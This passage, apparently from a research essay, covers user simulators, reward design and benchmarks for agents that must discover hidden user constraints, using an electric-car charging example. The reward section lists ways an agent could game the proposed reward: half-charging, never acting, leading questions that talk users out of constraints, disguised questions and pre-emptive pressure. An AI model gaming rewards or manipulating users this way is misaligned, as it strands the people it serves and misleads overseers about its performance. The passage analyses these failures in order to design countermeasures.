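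The patient version then helped 76 people recreate pictures. They got closer matches while answering 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. But each question was about 21 words longer, and the average exchange grew from 195 words to 267. Penalizing an agent only for the number of questions it asks creates an incentive to make each one longer, even if nobody intended that.

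### Simulators that learn from people

A simulated user is usually a language model told to act like a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared this kind of simulator with one they fine-tuned on messages from real chatbot users. They trained one agent with each simulator and had 283 people use the agents for writing tasks. People preferred the agent trained with the role-playing simulator to the original agent 51% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58% of the time. In a separate automated test, using a larger model for the role-playing didn't improve the agents, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

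*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the simulator itself by reinforcement learning. A language model judges how hard the simulator's messages are to distinguish from the real user's, so the simulator doesn't have to reproduce one recorded reply.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, also taught their user simulator 13 kinds of behaviour found in real conversations, such as hiding how the user will judge the result, gradually changing the request, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They also scored higher with all nine simulated users that neither group had trained with, but Phan and colleagues didn't test these agents with people.

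Their simulator also produces a private thought before each message. During training, a coaching model reads this thought and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. The training then favours words the agent would have been more likely to use if it had seen the note. This raised the average to 31.1. For example, a simulated night worker might think "I can't wait until midnight, but I don't want to say why" and type only "no". The agent could then learn to accept the refusal without an explanation.

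These simulators may not behave enough like people. Those that learn from chat records also miss constraints that users hide, such as a second job they never mention to the chatbot. For household agents, it would make sense to combine the two approaches by learning the user's manner from real conversations and having a developer supply the hidden constraint.

### A proposed reward for the household

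The following reward is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It adds penalties for breaking constraints, asking needless questions and pressing a user who has refused:

$$R = B - 30V - 0.5\,(Q + N) - 5P$$

- B is the benefit of a plan that works: 2 for midnight, 1.2 for 9 p.m. and 0 for no change.
- V is 1 if the plan breaks a constraint, whether or not anyone mentioned it. It is also 1 if the agent asks for permission and then acts without getting a yes.
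- Q is the number of questions, and N is how many of them were needless, because no likely answer would have changed the plan or the agent could have looked the answer up.
- P is the number of times the agent returns to a refused option when nothing relevant has changed, or asks the user to justify the refusal.

Suppose the car leaves at 11 p.m. An agent that asks about the morning and charges at 9 p.m. gets a reward of 0.7. If it proposes midnight, accepts the refusal and keeps the 6 p.m. start, it gets −0.5. If it proposes midnight twice and acts on a reluctant yes, it gets −36. Because midnight is never worth more than 2, a penalty of 5 for pressing the user outweighs the gain even if pressing always works. A developer who counted savings over a month would need a larger penalty, since one yes could then be worth 60.

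An agent could raise B by charging the car only halfway, which lowers the bill. The training program should therefore check the battery when the car leaves and count a half charge as a broken constraint.

An agent can most easily avoid the penalty for V by never changing anything, so the practice households must include many that can wait. It can also avoid the penalty, less obviously, by talking the user out of the constraint. If the program treats "I suppose I could take a taxi" as removing the 11 p.m. deadline, the agent will learn to ask leading questions. The program should score the plan against the hidden fact unless the user chose the taxi after the agent had stated the fare and the saving. It should also score plans that nobody complains about, or the agent will learn to make risky changes when the worker cannot complain because their phone is in a locker.

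To keep Q low, an agent could combine several questions or disguise one as a statement, such as "I'll assume nobody needs the car tonight." To counter this, the program can count each fact the agent tries to obtain and add a small penalty for length. Stated assumptions are sometimes useful, so they should carry a smaller penalty than questions, but silence after one shouldn't count as permission. The agent could also easily manipulate N by changing the charging time by one minute depending on the answer, which would make any question look useful. A question should therefore count as useful only if the answer could change the value of the plan by more than the penalty for asking.

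P is probably the hardest term to define. After a resident refuses midnight, the agent could suggest 12:05, ask the other resident, or call the second request a reminder. The program should judge the agent's proposal, not its wording, and apply a refusal to the whole household until someone withdraws it. The agent could also apply pressure before anyone refuses, such as by saying that most neighbours already charge after midnight. P wouldn't count this, because nobody has refused yet. Some simulated residents should therefore give in to such pressure even though the car leaves at 11, so that the agent strands the driver and loses 30.

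## Testing whether agents handle hidden constraints

An agent can earn high rewards by learning how one simulator behaves, so a developer also needs tests that differ from the training. For the night worker's 11 p.m. departure, the tests should measure three abilities separately, because an agent can be good at one and bad at the others. If the hospital roster is in a calendar the agent can open, the agent should find it without asking. If only the residents know about the shift, the agent should ask them. If they won't say or don't reply, it should still choose a plan that doesn't strand the driver.

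### Finding what is already on record

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The phone is set to stereo, with the balance far to the right. If the agent only connects the AirPods, it has done what the user asked, but one listener will hear very little. The agent can read these settings, so it should switch to mono, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing.

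A model passed only if it met every requirement of a request. In the February 2026 results, GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3% of the time and meeting 73% of the requirements on average. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the time, but GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%. These figures probably understate how well the models would do on everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a request only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

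Among 156 runs in which a model met only some of the requirements, a common failure was acting without first checking the calendar, the connected devices or the accessibility settings. The household agent would make the same mistake if it scheduled the car without opening a calendar it could read. The models could not ask the user anything, so the scores don't show what the models would do when a constraint is not on record.

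### Asking for what only the user knows

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do and deleted one or two pieces of information from each, such as which dataset to use. They then ran agents on the shortened tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. This produced 285 tasks in tool use, office work and coding. A simulated user knew the deleted information and supplied it when an agent asked. The table shows the results for the 100 tool-use tasks, where a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

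| Model | Completed without asking | Completed when able to ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |

With full instructions, Opus 4.5 had completed all of these tasks, so asking recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points it lost when instructions were incomplete. How often a model asked also depended on the kind of work. On the coding tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and its completion rate rose from 69% to 91%. So even if an agent asks about missing files, a developer can't assume it will also ask about a car.

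Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the instructions said the user was waiting to help, but only 124 when they said the user was very busy. Asking also raised its partial credit by less when the user was busy, 16.7 points instead of 25.6. An agent told not to disturb a night worker might likewise skip the question about the car.

Asking the user can resolve ambiguities that further searching does not. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested 11 models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 web research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguities or errors in each. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly when its instructions did not mention ambiguity. At ambiguous steps, models succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they kept searching and then guessed.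 The models chose when to ask, so they may have asked at easier steps, but the gap appeared in all nine models in this comparison.

A model can also ask good questions but rarely ask them. Qwen3.6-Max asked about one question per 14 tasks, yet roughly 95% of its questions were accurate. Reminding ten models that a request might be ambiguous raised their average score from 28.6% to 33.7%.

A question helps only if the agent gets a good answer and uses it well. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave open models 500 planning problems in which the user had stated only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the user expected, which contained clues to the unstated goals. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but they had been told to name the goals, which gave them little reason to ask.

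When the instructions told the models to ask the user questions, the results depended on the problem. Gemma-4-26B identified all the goals in 42% of block-stacking problems, up from 13%. On rover problems, Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell from 52% to 37%, and the share of its answers that included goals the user didn't have rose from 5% to 34%. The language model that played the user sometimes gave wrong information, which may explain part of the fall.

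### Facts that emerge along the way

Users think of some facts only after the agent mentions something relevant. *ACCORD* (2026) includes such facts in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. For example, a simulated shopper for running shoes may want carbon-fibre plates but realize this only when the agent describes a shoe that has them. A general question such as "Anything else?" does not prompt the shopper to mention them.

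Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the five models. In the shopping tasks it completed, it met about 80% of the firm requirements that a direct question could reveal, but only 23% of those that depended on the agent mentioning the right feature. It satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. Instructing models to decide at each step whether to ask did not reliably help. With that instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 finished 57% of travel tasks, down from 100%, because it used up its turns on questions.

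*π-BENCH* (2026) tests both looking things up and asking. Five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, each give the agent 20 tasks over a series of sessions. The benchmark scores task completion separately from *proactivity*, the share of unstated needs that the agent meets or asks about before the user has to mention them. Among nine models, GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion score, 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completion but only 43.1% for proactivity.

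Kimi K2.5 could do this because the simulated user eventually supplies whatever the agent has missed. In the household example, the resident would always mention the 11 p.m. departure in time. When the researchers removed earlier related sessions, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completion by only 2.5, so memory seems to help mainly by saving users from repeating themselves.

### When the user does not say

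None of these six benchmarks includes a user who knows about a constraint and refuses to reveal it. Two studies described earlier come closer. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study, simulated users brushed off a fifth of the questions, and Bao and colleagues masked parts of users' replies. But both studies mainly measured how well the agent did the task. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still press someone who has said no, or treat their silence as permission.

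The scores also apply only to the models tested. In the telecom support tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any OpenAI model in these six benchmarks, gained 31.9 points from asking. So newer models may do much better on the second ability, though that result doesn't show how they behave when a user refuses to answer.

### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose 100 households ask for a lower bill, and in 20 of them someone leaves in the car at 11 p.m. Success means saving money without stranding anyone. With the values used earlier, moving the charge to midnight gains 2, charging at 9 p.m. gains 1.2, stranding a driver loses 30, and each question loses 0.5. All users answer truthfully.

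| What the agent does | Success rate | Drivers stranded | Questions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves every charge to midnight | 80% | 20 | 0 | −440 |
| Never changes anything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks each household one useful question | 100% | 0 | 100 | 134 |
| Asks each household ten questions | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | −316 |

The agent that guesses has a far higher success rate than the one that does nothing, even though it strands 20 people. The agent that asks ten questions has the same success rate as the one that asks a single question. If only five of the households had the 11 p.m. departure, guessing would succeed 95% of the time.

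A test should therefore report broken constraints separately, along with how serious they were. It should also report how often the agent succeeds on every attempt, because the night worker needs the car on every shift. Pu and colleagues count a task as completed if any of three attempts works. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success each night would pass that test 87.5% of the time, but it would get all three nights right only 12.5% of the time.

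The number of questions measures part of the burden on the user, but not whether the questions were useful. Pu and colleagues divide the improvement from asking by the number of questions. On the tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both improved by 32 points, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07. This ratio can favor an agent that seldom asks. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.24 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.04, although GPT-5.2 improved more overall.

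A more direct check is to replay the conversation with a different answer. After the agent asks whether anyone needs the car before morning, the tester replies "no" in one run and "yes, at 11 p.m." in another. If the agent picks the same charging time in both runs, the answer did not affect its action. The tester then has to check whether the question was relevant. Asking about the make of the charger is pointless, but an agent that asks when the car is needed and ignores the reply has a planning fault.

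To measure the remaining burden, a test can record the length and timing of the questions and ask users how tiring they found them. Users' ratings are useful, but they can't replace checking the outcome, because a resident who is happy with the agent at 6 p.m. may find the battery empty at 11 p.m.

### Simulated users and real people

Language models simulated all the user replies in these benchmarks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulators tended to give complete details at the start and respond politely to mistakes, while people wrote shorter messages and complained more. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with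 1% of GPT-4o's.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to match what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviors became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The automatic scores also differed from participants' judgments. When the benchmark marked a conversation as a failure, participants judged it successful 71% of the time. When it marked one as a success, they judged it a failure or only partly successful a third of the time. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

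Simulators can also represent some groups of people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 online shopping tasks with an agent based on the older GPT-4o. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulators' results were also further from the real ones for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were too small to distinguish from chance.

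Simulated scores were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. On tasks where it succeeded with the simulated user 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39% of the American participants. A developer therefore can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

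These findings cast most doubt on the measured gains from asking questions, which depend on how freely users answer. How often an agent asks a first question is probably more reliable, because the agent decides whether to ask before the user replies, though the user's opening message may still affect that decision. *Implicit Intelligence* avoids unrealistic replies because its users never reply, but its authors' views of what users expect may not hold for everyone.

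In both comparisons, participants played customers whose needs came from written instructions. They did not have to disclose private facts about themselves, such as a second job or an empty bank account, so real users may reveal even less.

### Matched pairs of residents

A household test could use pairs of simulated residents who look the same to the agent. Both have started charging their electric car at 6 p.m. for the past 30 evenings, both send the request "Please cut our electricity bill", and both cancel a charge scheduled for midnight. One resident can't wait until midnight because the car leaves at 11 p.m. The other resident's car stays home, and this resident likes a full battery by dinner but would wait until midnight to save $2 a night or more. Waiting saves $2.50 a night, so this resident would agree if the agent mentioned the saving.

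The test also needs a control, a household with the same charging history where nobody minds waiting and nobody cancels the midnight charge. Without it, an agent could do well by treating every user as constrained. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific data analysis, similarly uses controls so that agents can't score well by being suspicious of everything.

Each household appears in several versions, in which the resident answers fully, answers partly, refuses or stays silent. The table shows what the agent should do in each.

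| Reply | Car leaves at 11 | Resident likes it full by dinner | Nobody minds waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Offer 9 p.m. | Mention the $2.50 and let the resident decide | Charge at midnight |
| "Midnight won't work" | Offer 9 p.m. once | Offer 9 p.m. once | Does not arise |
| "I'd rather not say" | Keep 6 p.m. | Keep 6 p.m. | Keep 6 p.m. |
| No reply | Keep 6 p.m. | Keep 6 p.m. | Keep 6 p.m. |

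The agent should treat the two residents in a pair differently only when their answers differ. If both refuse to explain, the test shouldn't penalise the agent for missing a saving it had no way to discover. The agent should lose marks if it asks for a reason again or proposes midnight a second time.

The tester should score pairs as well as individuals. Suppose that, in the versions with full answers, an agent treats every cancellation as a sign of a constraint. It handles the night worker correctly but never tells the other resident about the $2.50, so it gets half of the individuals right and none of the pairs. An agent that always argues for midnight would get the same scores by making the opposite mistake.

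To check that the residents look the same, the tester can show a second model everything the agent sees before it asks a question, then have the second model pick the resident who has the constraint. If the second model is right clearly more than half the time, some detail reveals the answer. In another version of the test, the agent can open a calendar that contains the roster. The agent should then read the calendar, and a question about the shift counts as unnecessary.

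Evaluators should report results separately for constrained and unconstrained households, because the mix in the test won't match real life. Suppose an agent strands 10% of constrained households and needlessly questions 60% of the rest. Out of 1,000 households, it would strand 2 and needlessly question 588 if 2% were constrained, but strand 20 and needlessly question 480 if 20% were.

Detecting rare failures also requires many trials. If an agent strands nobody in 100 independent trials with constrained households, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

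Before relying on the results, the developer should repeat part of the test with people. Some could play assigned roles, like the actors who posed as patients in the studies of doctors. Others should have real constraints, which they tell a researcher privately before talking to the agent. At this stage, the agent should only propose schedules, not carry them out, so that its mistakes don't leave anyone stranded.

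### Measuring what happens in homes

A field trial can then randomly assign households to use the agent or keep their usual schedule, or to use one of two versions of the agent. Overrides are the easiest outcome to count. Suppose 13% of households override a typical change and the developer hopes that asking first will reduce this to 10%. If each household faces one change, the trial needs about 1,800 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent that never changes anything has no overrides, so researchers should also report savings.

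Researchers should also keep households that leave in the analysis, because removing those that often opt out makes the override rate look better. They should count every household originally assigned to each group and compare how many leave. If each group had 1,000 households, and 60 left one group while 30 left the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers should also ask people why they left, because some will have moved house.

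Serious harm, such as a missed shift or a dangerously hot bedroom, is rarer, and an average can hide it. Suppose 3% of households rely on medical equipment. A trial with 1,000 households in each group would include about 30 of them in the group using the agent. If none of the 30 came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be close to 10%. Researchers would need to recruit more such households and compare those using the agent with similar households not using it. Comparing them with healthy households would mix the agent's effects with those of illness.

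Follow-up interviews can establish why people overrode the agent. An interviewer who does not work for the agent's developer could ask about a random sample of overrides and sort them by whether they resulted from constraints, preferences, misunderstandings or distrust. A sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share due to constraints to within about 10 percentage points, if people answered honestly.

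Researchers also need a sample of changes that nobody overrode. If the night worker finds the battery empty at 11 and pays $60 for a taxi, the log shows only a change that the household appeared to accept.
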